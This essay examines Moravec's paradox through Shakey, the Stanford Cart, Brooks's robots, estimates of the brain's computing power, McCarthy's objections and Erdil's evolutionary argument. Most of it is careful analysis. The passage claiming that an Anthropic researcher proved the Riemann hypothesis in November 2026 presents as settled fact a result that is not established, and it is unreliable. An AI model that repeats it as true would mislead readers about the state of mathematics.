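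The team then had to make the environment suit the camera. They built rectangular blocks and wedges and painted them plain red, grey or white. They had first used black instead of red for contrast, but black didn't reflect enough light for the range-finder. They chose floor tiles with no visible markings and used overhead lights and pale walls to remove nearly all the shadows. According to Moravec, even in these rooms the vision system took about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene. The team concluded that their first step towards general vision was "very small indeed".

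Planning went much better. Shakey's most famous task was to push a block off a platform. The robot could not reach the block from the floor or climb the platform's side, so it had to find a ramp and push it into place. The second version of Shakey, finished in 1971, planned with a program called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver).

STRIPS keeps a list of statements that are currently true, such as "the block is on the platform". It describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can do it, and its effects, which are the statements that the action adds to the list or removes from it. In simplified form, the actions for this task look like this:

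| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the ramp to the platform | The robot is on the floor beside the ramp | The ramp is against the platform | The ramp is in its old place |
| Drive up the ramp | The robot is on the floor and the ramp is against the platform | The robot is on the platform | The robot is on the floor |
| Push the block off | The robot and the block are on the platform | The block is on the floor | The block is on the platform |

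The planner can work backwards from the goal of having the block on the floor. The robot can push the block off the platform, but it must be on the platform first. It can get there by driving up the ramp, but the ramp must first be against the platform. It can push the ramp into place, but it must go to the ramp first. Reversing these steps gives the plan.

Shakey's first version, finished in 1969, planned by proving theorems and ran into what researchers call the frame problem. Raphael's example is a robot that has to close an open window on the other side of a room. The robot can close the window once it gets there, but the program must also prove that the window will still be open. The proof needs a separate rule that moving around the room does not close windows. A larger world would need a huge number of such rules. STRIPS avoids this by assuming that an action changes only what is in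 its list of effects.

That assumption is safe in a closed domain, and SRI's painted rooms were nearly closed. In a living room, pushing a ramp might also drag the carpet and knock over a lamp.

A more basic problem was that the first version turned each plan directly into a series of movements, with no way to check whether they had worked. As a result, Raphael writes, a long plan had "virtually no chance of being successful", even if it was essentially correct. The second version checked its progress and could change the plan when something went wrong.

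In *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, Darrach (1970) told readers of *Life* that Shakey had rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, found the ramp and pushed the block off the platform. Moravec says the robot physically carried out this task only piecemeal, and he writes in a caption in his 1998 book that Shakey could carry out its plans over a period of hours "on a very good day". His version fits much better with what SRI's own researchers wrote. Darrach also quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The article deserves some caution, but if the quotation is accurate, Minsky did not expect a machine that could grease a car to take any longer to develop than one that could read Shakespeare.

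### The Stanford Cart looks before it moves

The hour Shakey spent on vision is fairly weak evidence that seeing is hard because, according to Moravec, the team left seeing and control mostly to staff engineers and undergraduates, and the vision program was inefficient. The Stanford Cart is a better test because its builders put perception first. Its budget was smaller than Shakey's, and its only instrument was a television camera.

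*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how the Cart judged distance. At each stop, its camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 small patches in the middle picture that would be easy to recognize again, such as corners with strong contrast, and looked for them in the other eight. Nearby things shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the size of the shift gave the distance. The program combined the estimates from all 36 possible pairs of pictures, because correct matches agreed with each other and wrong ones tended not to.

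The program treated an object such as a chair as a cluster of points to avoid, without identifying it. It planned a path around the clusters and moved the Cart about a metre. Then it took nine more pictures and used them to work out how far the Cart had actually gone, because the motors were too crude to give a reliable measure of the distance.

Vision took up only part of the 15-minute pauses that made the Cart's journeys last five hours. About a third of the time went on digitizing the pictures, because the equipment was so unreliable that the program took 30 raw images to make one good one. Another third went on finding and matching the patches, and the rest went on keeping track of obstacles, planning the path and drawing diagrams of what the program was doing. So 15 minutes overstates how long the computer needed for vision, although even five minutes per metre would be very slow.

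Moravec recorded three full runs. The two indoors were nearly perfect, although one ended early because the battery was low and the computer was busy. The outdoor run went less well because the program used the edges of shadows as landmarks, and the shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops. The program also miscalculated the Cart's movements, so it recorded the same obstacles in several places and treated a clear path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to erase this map, and the Cart then drove into a cardboard obstacle.

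In the test runs, the Cart's program never failed to see a chair in front of it, but about half the time it missed a tree or rock made of clean white cardboard with flat faces. Moravec had built these to match shapes from a drawing program and called them "a terrible mistake". They were much like the solids that Roberts's program was designed for. The Cart needed rich detail to match from one picture to the next, and a plain white face has none. This is a problem for the idea that blocks are a simple version of ordinary vision, because how easy a scene is depends on the method. Moravec also found blocks-world methods completely inappropriate for the scenes his robot met.

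The Cart's speed also depended on the task. It could follow a white line in real time, and it could drive along a road with pauses of 15 seconds, steering by points on the horizon. It needed 15 minutes to find its way around arbitrary objects. Industry took advantage of this difference by changing buildings so that machines had less to perceive. By 1984, driverless forklifts were following wires under the floors of frozen-food warehouses, and mail carts were following invisible paint along office corridors. People still had to step in when something unexpected got in the way.

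A small vision error can also ruin a good plan. Moravec imagines sending a robot to the third door along a hallway to fetch a cup. The second door is covered in garish posters and the light is poor, so the robot misses it and goes through the fourth door instead, which leads to a staircase. Moravec's solution is a separate program that constantly checks for drops and takes control if it detects one.

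### Brooks's robots without a central reasoner

Brooks went further and removed the central planner. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argues that AI had gone wrong by treating perception as a way of supplying a reasoning program with a list of facts. Which facts are needed depends on what the robot is trying to do. The symbolic description in the monkey and bananas problem, for example, would not help a robot decide whether the bananas are rotten.

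Brooks proposed building intelligence from the bottom up, starting with machines that sense and act in the real world. He argued, using a version of the evolutionary explanation, that language and expert knowledge appeared late and developed quickly, so they should be fairly simple once the rest is in place. He considered the objection that symbols were the crucial invention and that AI can therefore start with them, and answered that robots based on symbols had performed worse than his own. This evidence is relevant, but it compares the two approaches on the kind of task his robots were built for.

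His other main idea is that "the world is its own best model". A robot that keeps checking its surroundings doesn't need to store a detailed description that may go out of date. This is attractive given the Cart's outdoor run, where the robot's record of old obstacles ended up blocking a clear path. But erasing the record did not help the Cart see the cardboard in front of it, so a robot that relies on the world instead of a map needs senses good enough to detect what is there.

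Brooks organized his robots in layers, each linking sensors to motors. The lowest layer of his first robot, Allen, kept it from hitting things. This layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and added the pushes to get a direction. A second layer made the robot wander by choosing a random direction about every ten seconds. A third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override some of the signals below it, but the lower layers kept running, so Allen still avoided obstacles while it explored.

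Later robots did more. Genghis, a one-kilogram robot with six legs, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat. Herbert went into offices and took empty soda cans from desks. It used a laser to find a can and line itself up, but the program that did this never signaled to the arm that a can was there. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam between its fingers, so Herbert also took a can if a person put one in its hand.

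Herbert did this with 24 slow processors, and two toy cars called Tom and Jerry chased moving objects using a single chip with 256 logic gates. These robots show that some sensing and movement needs very little computation. That complicates the computing claim but doesn't refute it, because none of them could see or handle objects the way a one-year-old can. Herbert's laser measured depth directly, and its hand only had to handle one kind of object.

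Critics often told Brooks that his approach could not scale up to harder tasks. He replied that nobody complains when a medical program cannot climb a mountain, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it does not play chess. He wanted to be allowed to work step by step, as symbolic researchers had been.

This is a good defence of studying simple robots, but it is less convincing as an answer to the objection, because Brooks also thought he had found the foundation of intelligence as a whole. He acknowledges the tension. Shakey's ramp task shows what is missing. To see why it should fetch the ramp, a robot has to consider a situation in which the ramp is already against the platform. It can't see that situation by looking at the room, because it hasn't happened yet, and Herbert had no way to represent it.

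Another robot, Toto, is a partial answer. It recognized landmarks such as walls and corridors, and assigned a small piece of its control network to each one. When someone chose a destination by pressing a button, a signal spread from that place through its neighbours and guided the robot there. Toto could therefore make and use a map without a central planner, but getting to a known place is still much easier than working out that a ramp would help.

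Brooks admitted that both sides were relying on hope. Symbolic researchers hoped sophisticated reasoning in simple worlds would carry over to messy ones, while he hoped simple behaviour in messy worlds would lead to something more sophisticated. He still did not know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together, or how to build larger systems automatically. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he conceded that nothing built so far came close to what many people hoped for.

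## How much computation seeing and reasoning take

Brooks's robots needed very little computing power, but none of them could look at a room and make sense of it as a person does. Moravec believed that computers were far too slow for that, and he made several estimates of how much faster they would need to be. These estimates are the main evidence for the computing claim.

### A hundred thousand computers for human vision

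Moravec made the case in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), an essay he revised over the next two years. He started with simple operators, calculations that a program repeats at every point of a picture. One operator subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area from each point's brightness, which makes edges stand out.

In the 1978 version, Moravec treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture with a million points, because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. He assumed that the visual cortex, which processes this picture, does as much computation for its thickness as the retina. The cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operator, so he estimated that it applies a thousand operators to each picture. At ten pictures a second, that makes 10,000 operators a second.

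The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds to apply one operator to a picture of this size. The shortfall was therefore:

10,000 operators per second × 160 seconds per operator = 1.6 million

Keeping up with human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a program may not need to apply every operator to every part of every picture, but he had no measurements to support the lower figure. He also admitted that the shortfall depended on how the computer was used. Programs in Lisp, a convenient language popular in AI, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, while a single machine might be enough if engineers rewired its components for this one job.

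His second method gave a similar answer. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. A PDP-10 managed about 8.5 million by the same measure, so the ratio is nearly five million, though Moravec called it about a million. This method is less convincing than the first because it counts changes of state whether or not they accomplish anything, so a device that produced random noise would score very well.

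Slow computers also made it hard to find better programs. Moravec often had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, before he could tell whether a change to the Stanford Cart's program had helped. He could not reasonably try ideas that would make the program 10 or 100 times slower, even when they needed little extra programming and looked almost certain to work.

### From the retina to the brain

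By 1997 Moravec had a better starting point. The retina does some processing of its own, detecting edges and motion before it sends anything to the brain, and robot vision programs do much the same job. They need about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina makes about a million detections per picture and handles about ten pictures a second:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

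Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching all of it would take 100 million MIPS.

The retina estimate is fairly solid because it compares two systems that do similar work. Scaling it up to the brain is much more doubtful because it assumes that tissue throughout the brain does about as much useful computation as retinal tissue, even in regions whose workings are largely unknown.

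The estimate also depends on whether one scales up from the retina to the brain by number of neurons or by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he used the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. He later used volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. The estimate thus rose tenfold without any new discovery about what the brain computes. Scaling only by the neuron counts in his 1997 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give 1 trillion, a hundredth of the estimate by volume.

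Erdil instead estimates the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second on average, and Erdil treats each firing as roughly one multiplication and one addition. The result is similar to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second for the whole brain |
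|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Comparing switching in the brain and in circuits | 10^12 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Scaling up the retina by number of neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1997 | Scaling up the retina by volume | 10^14 |
| Erdil, 2024 | Counting synapses and how often they fire | 10^14 to 10^16 |

The last two estimates overlap, but they measure slightly different things. Moravec's is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He thought it was probably too low for simulating neurons one at a time.

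A tenfold error would shift Moravec's forecasts by a little over three years, because he thought computers were doubling in power every year by the late 1990s. The computing claim depends more on his estimate for the retina than on his estimate for the brain. The retina doesn't recognize anything, but Moravec thought matching it would take about 1,000 MIPS. A typical AI computer in 1980 had about 1 MIPS.

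### The check against chess

Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, which had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second using special chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match that speed.

By Moravec's estimate, this is 1/30 of a brain. Kasparov and Deep Blue played about equally well, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. He concluded that the match supported his estimate. Written out, the argument is:

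efficiency × brainpower = 3 million MIPS

Neither number on the left is known. An efficiency of 1/3 would put the brain at about 10 million MIPS, and 1/300 would put it at about a billion. Moravec had no independent way to measure Kasparov's efficiency, and his own figures suggest efficiency varies enormously between tasks. He estimated that people do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which would be an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14.

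The argument also assumes that Kasparov had to do as much computation as Deep Blue to play as well. Deep Blue relied mainly on speed, looking ahead an average of fourteen half-moves, and its designers did not try to make it think like a person. If Kasparov used a more efficient method, his brain could have played as well with much less computation, and the match would not establish even a minimum for the brain's computing power.

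Deep Blue is a better test of the computing claim. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so Moravec's reduced estimate for human vision comes to about 100,000 MIPS, and Deep Blue had thirty times that. By Moravec's figures, playing chess like a world champion took more computation than seeing does, at least with Deep Blue's method. The claim is much more accurate for ordinary skill. Samuel's checkers program beat a former state champion on an IBM 704, which had only a fraction of 1 MIPS.

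### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, wrote a page of objections within weeks. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argued that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He also saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. Moravec later recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

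McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. But Moravec had written that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions that would work if computers were fast enough, and McCarthy thought this was "simply false."

His best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If fully processing a picture takes a thousand operators, and a PDP-10 applies each one in 160 seconds, the job should take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model, the KL-10, should need only about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If lack of speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to show a computer understanding one picture, however slowly.

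This objection is strong because a slow computer can usually run the same program as a fast one, if it has enough memory and someone is willing to wait. Memory was a problem, since a million-point picture with eight bits per point would nearly have filled a PDP-10's main memory. But the larger problem was that nobody had a program that would have understood the picture even after running for 44 hours.

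Moravec's complaint about slow experiments is a partial answer. At 44 hours per picture, a researcher with a computer running day and night could process fewer than 200 pictures a year, which is very few for finding out what works. A program that had to learn from a million pictures would need about 5,000 years to go through them once. So a PDP-10 might have been useless for developing a good vision program, even if it could have run one slowly.

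Moravec compared AI to aviation, writing that "with enough power anything will fly". The comparison holds if researchers already have a method that works poorly and improves with more computing power. Chess had one, because Shannon's method generally plays better the more moves ahead it searches. In 1976, researchers had no comparable method for vision that they could run on a larger machine.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

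They had little chance to try, because AI researchers did not get larger machines for a long time. By Moravec's account, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

The computers used in AI research gained little power from the mid-1960s to the end of the 1980s because spending on each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) describes laboratories using ten-million-dollar computers in the mid-1960s, million-dollar ones in the 1970s, hundred-thousand-dollar ones in the early 1980s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the end of that decade. Defence funding shrank after the Vietnam War, and more research groups had to share what was left. Moravec also blames habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful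 enough.

This helps explain why Moravec's early forecasts were too optimistic. He had imagined connecting a million cheap processors in a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, but no such project took place.

After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. During those years machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive long distances. The timing fits the claim about computing power well but does not prove it, because researchers were also improving their methods and collecting more data.

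Chess was the main exception to the long stall. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess projects for the publicity, and over forty years the number of move sequences that chess programs could explore grew ten-million-fold. As a result, Deep Blue had 3 million MIPS for chess alone, thousands of times more than robots had for all their tasks, so its victory is poor evidence that chess is easier than seeing.

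### What more power did for vision

Moravec's best evidence for the computing claim may be his list of what vision programs could do in practice at different computer speeds. At 1 MIPS they could follow a white line, at 10 track a complicated grey patch, and at 100 follow a fairly unpredictable road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. Some programs could already pick parts out of a jumbled bin at 10 MIPS, but they took about an hour. This supports McCarthy's point that a slow computer can do the same job given more time, but only once somebody has written the program.

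More computing power also changed how people wrote these programs. Moravec found that at 1 MIPS, the best results came from carefully hand-crafted code. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against so many possibilities that it did better by learning the details than by having a programmer set them. Early text readers used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and later ones learned unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

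Computer vision eventually changed in the same way. The systems behind the 2012 advance in image recognition learned from large collections of labelled photographs. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a vision researcher who had spent months at Oxford designing network structures by hand. In early 2021 a simple system outperformed those designs because its training used far more computation. The researcher then discovered Moravec's 1976 essay and concluded that its view of computing power had been available for fifty years.

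Moravec was right that AI needed far more computing power, and right to doubt that cleverness would make up for the lack of it. McCarthy was also right that more power would not be enough for the methods most AI researchers were using in 1976. Learning from data gave vision a method that improved as computers got faster, as search had done for chess. The idea was at least as old as Rosenblatt's Perceptron, but it needed better training methods, more data and much faster computers to work well.

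McCarthy's other claim is harder to judge. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Nobody has written such a program, but nobody can show that it is impossible either, and the claim remains open mostly because it is so hard to test.

### What reasoning costs to run

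The computing claim is also that formal reasoning takes little computation. In closed domains this was sometimes true, even for reasoning at a very high level. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It executed about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions over five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which by Moravec's estimate is as much computation as a brain does in a second and a half.

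The strongest reasoning systems of 2026 work very differently. In October, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from many areas of mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), costing $100 to $1,000. Almost every result came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

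The three-hour average may leave out failed attempts. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so if every attempt took equally long, each result took about 32 hours, including the failures.

Comparing this with seeing requires the number of operations per token, which OpenAI's announcement does not give. If it is a trillion, which is only a guess, three hours of thinking takes between 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 operations. By Moravec's reduced estimate, three hours of human vision takes about 10^15. Research mathematics would then need at least a thousand times as much computation as seeing. Even if the guess is ten times too high, the ratio is still at least a hundred.

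That is the opposite of the computing claim, but the comparison is between rare expertise and something almost everyone can do. It also doesn't show that mathematics has to take so much computation, since a general-purpose model may be an inefficient way to prove theorems. The amount of computation looks modest compared with a brain's. At Erdil's rates, a brain would take between two minutes and a little over two days to perform the same number of operations, and mathematicians often spend years on an open problem.

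Some results certainly took more computation. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most important in the October release, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. Binder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself on 20 November. The proof is 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation it took, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

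The two kinds of task also have different time limits. A mathematician can wait three hours for a proof, but a robot has to see a falling cup in time to catch it. SemiAnalysis, which writes about the chip industry, points out that developers can build a language model first and then find the hardware to run it. Robot developers have to start with what the robot can run and build a model within that limit. So limited computing power can hold back a robot more than a reasoning program, even if the robot's task needs fewer operations in total.

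### What a skill costs to acquire

A skill takes computation to learn as well as to run, but copies of a trained model don't have to repeat the learning. Moravec expected robot makers to do the learning on large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, and copy the results into every machine.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how many operations it took to train various models. Erdil gives a comparable figure for people, multiplying the brain's operations per second by the roughly one billion seconds in the first thirty years of life.

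| Learner | Operations used in learning |
|---|---|
| Noisy Student (2019), a model that classifies photographs | 3 × 10^22 |
| GR00T-N1.5 (2025), a model that controls robots | 6 × 10^23 |
| A human brain by age 30 | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| GPT-4 (2023), a language model | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (2025), a language model trained for reasoning | 5 × 10^26 |

A computer running at 1 MIPS would need about 16 trillion years to do the calculations used to train Grok 4. This doesn't refute McCarthy, who was hoping for a much better method, but the method that worked could not have been used on such a computer. Grok 4's scale is no longer unusual. Epoch AI lists Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

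Even these figures leave out much of the computation. Companies run many experiments before they train the final model, and Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the computation for research and development at each of the three companies it studied. Total spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That money pays for running models as well as training them.

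Grok 4 took over 800 times as much computation to train as the robot model, GR00T-N1.5, but this doesn't refute the computing claim. Besides formal reasoning, Grok 4 learned languages, facts and programming, and there is no obvious way to separate the computation used for learning to prove theorems from the rest. The levels of skill differ too. Classifying photographs is only part of seeing, and a model that could handle objects as well as a child might need far more training than GR00T-N1.5 had.

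More training would probably help robots. In the meta-analysis *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) found that performance on robotic tasks improves with more data, larger models and more computation. Yet in 2025 the largest models for handling objects used only about 1% as much computation as the leading models in other fields. Epoch AI doubts that a lack of computing power explains this, because many of the best robot models come from companies that train much larger models of other kinds. It suggests that these companies don't have enough robot data to make good use of more computation, and that the robots' hardware may also limit progress.

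In 2024 the leading AI systems used at least as much computation as the brain and learned from much more data, but the brain was still better at many tasks. Erdil infers that the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks, which is close to McCarthy's belief that ideas were what AI lacked. But this inference depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain does a hundred times more computation than the top of Erdil's range, thirty years of learning comes to 10^27 operations, twice what it took to train Grok 4, and a shortage of computing power could still partly explain why AI was worse at those tasks.

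## Why perception and movement might be harder to copy

Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms than computers for seeing and moving. If so, natural selection is the obvious candidate for their origin, and Moravec proposed it in *Mind Children*. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" about the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick". He argued that people perceive and move so well that they make difficult things look easy, and that reasoning seems difficult only because they have not yet mastered it. Narayanan quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and then argues against it.

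The argument has four premises:

1. Sensorimotor skills are up to a billion years old.
2. Natural selection goes on refining a skill over time.
3. The more refined a skill is, the harder it is for an engineer to reproduce.
4. Abstract thought is less than about 100,000 years old.

Together they imply that engineers should have much more trouble copying sight and movement than copying abstract thought.

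### How old the skills are

The figure of a billion years fits the nervous system in general better than it fits any particular skill. In a timeline that Moravec drew in 1978, the first nerve cells are a billion years old. Vertebrates appear more than 300 million years later, and tool use begins only about ten million years ago, so the human way of handling objects is quite young.

McCarthy had raised a doubt about such long spans in 1976, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a response to a draft of the essay on computing power. In that draft, Moravec instead used evolution to argue that intelligence couldn't be all that hard to build, because evolution needed only two billion years to get from lifeless matter to a technological civilization. McCarthy replied that evolution apparently spent most of this time "at the lower levels", perhaps on cells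 that did not yet reproduce sexually.

This only slightly weakens the argument of *Mind Children*. Even if organisms were too simple to have anything like human sight for nine tenths of Moravec's billion years, the remaining 100 million years would still be a thousand times as long as he allowed for abstract thought.

The claim that abstract thought is only about 100,000 years old is more doubtful, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Moravec. To show that intelligence had evolved more than once, he described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, goes back to its den, returns several times, and then wraps one arm around the cork and pulls. He also credited crows and ravens with recognizing groups of up to seven things without counting, compared with three or four for people. If animals so distantly related to people can solve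 a problem in two stages, the ability is probably much older than 100,000 years. Yet Shakey's planner also solved a two-stage problem when the robot fetched a ramp to reach a block, and planning was the part of Shakey that worked best.

Moravec could restrict "abstract thought" to things like algebra and formal logic. The premise would then be defensible, but the argument would no longer explain why planning was easy to automate.

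Narayanan has a more basic objection, suspecting that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that can be learned without sensorimotor knowledge. Moravec called reasoning the "thinnest veneer of human thought" and wrote that it works only because this much older knowledge supports it. If Narayanan is right, anyone who wants to copy reasoning has to copy that knowledge too.

The AI systems that proved hundreds of open mathematical results in 2026 have never crossed a room or picked anything up, which seems to be evidence against this objection. Narayanan could answer that mathematics is a closed domain, and that he is mainly thinking of open ones such as law and medicine. He could also say that the systems learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired some of the older knowledge second-hand. Both answers seem reasonable, but in giving the second he would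 concede that a machine can get this knowledge by reading, without going through anything like evolution.

### What selection does to a skill

Selection seems to need a lot of time. Erdil points out that even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become dominant in laboratory bacteria. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is about 4,000 human generations. That is enough time for some useful changes to spread, but perhaps not for them to build up into an elaborate new system.

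More time for evolution helps only if there is something left to improve. If selection quickly found the best possible design for an eye, another 200 million years would add nothing. Erdil acknowledges this, and treats AI's poor performance on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive, that evolution kept finding better designs. This is slightly circular, since AI's poor performance is what the theory is meant to explain.

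Flight doesn't fit well with the premise that more refined skills are harder to reproduce. Birds had been flying for more than 100 million years before the first aeroplane took off, and Moravec himself wrote in 1978 that people then far surpassed biological flight within a few decades. McCarthy's comment that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution" suggests a reason. Evolution can only modify animals that already exist, whereas an engineer can use a propeller or a wheel, or start from scratch. McCarthy was objecting to the idea that machines should use networks of neurons because animals do, but his point applies here too. The time evolution spent refining an animal's method matters much less to an engineer who uses a different one.

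Moravec partly agreed, writing that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". Flight also partly supports his view. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than birds, but no airliner can land on a twig in a gust of wind. Engineers seem to do well when they can choose which part of a skill to reproduce. They have less choice with a household robot, which has to cope with cups, stairs and doors made for human bodies.

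### Old and under strong selection

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important, but that a skill's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is to copy. Basic communication is very old, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore proposes that a skill should be hard to copy if it is old and also matters a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection has acted strongly on it throughout its history. Sight and movement meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old enough, but in Erdil's view being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of one's species is bad at it.

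This is an improvement, but the communication example is not very convincing. Computers exchange bits quickly because engineers designed both the sender and the receiver, and exchanging bits is a different skill from making oneself understood. Many animals also depend on calls to find a mate or warn of a predator, so it isn't obvious that selection on communication was weak. Nobody has a good way to measure how much selection a skill has had, and people may be tempted to decide how much it had after seeing what machines can do.

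Erdil also has a different view of what evolution produced. Moravec's phrase about a billion years of experience, if one takes it literally, runs into a problem of space. Recording the strength of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. (Two bits per pair would make it 750 megabytes, but this hardly affects the argument.)

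100 terabytes ÷ 400 megabytes = 250,000

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, and people share a good part of it with plants, which have no brain. Erdil calls this the genome information bottleneck. The genome has room only for general instructions, such as those for the brain's layout, how it learns, and some basic instincts. The connections have to form during each person's life. In AI terms, evolution is like designing a network and its training method, and childhood is like training the network.

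Some skills can still be innate despite the bottleneck. It rules out a separate entry for every connection, but a short rule can generate many connections, as a few lines of code can draw an elaborate pattern. A foal walks within hours of birth, when it has had almost no time to learn. Human infants take about a year, which fits Erdil's account better, but the argument can't establish how much of human sight and movement is innate.

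If evolution stored finished skills, engineers have to work each one out again, but if it produced an excellent learner, a machine that learns less well might still catch up by studying far more examples.

### Skills that vary little between people

Erdil uses the same theory to explain why the paradox surprises people. Strong selection tends to leave everyone with roughly the same ability. Nobody's genes make their metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but Erdil thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than a typical person, or than they are themselves. Chess therefore looks harder than controlling one's muscles, which almost everyone does well.

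This suggests that we could forecast automation by comparing a typical person with the best people after the same amount of training. The larger the gap, the less selection has probably refined the skill, and the sooner machines should master it. Erdil treats the gap as one signal among many and admits that it doesn't always work.

Readers argued about it in the comments. One pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whose level hardly anyone could reach with any amount of training. Another replied that walking and running are ancient skills, but gymnastics and basketball are not. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and a typical 30-year-old might walk the distance in nine, about 4.5 times as long. A typical person given 4.5 times as much thinking time as a top chess player would still not win. Marathon times and chess results have no common unit, so this comparison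 cannot show that ability varies more in chess.

Tic-tac-toe is a bigger problem for the proxy. A typical adult can play it as well as anyone in the world, because perfect play is easy to learn. The gap between typical and best players is therefore close to zero, so by this proxy tic-tac-toe should be among the last things a machine can do. A small gap can mean that selection has perfected a skill, or that the task takes little skill.

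In December 2024 Erdil used this reasoning to predict that AI would automate some kinds of work relatively early, namely the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels and music), and large parts of senior management. It would automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Erdil did not put teachers and pharmacists in this later group, even though they work in person, because their jobs don't need much dexterity.

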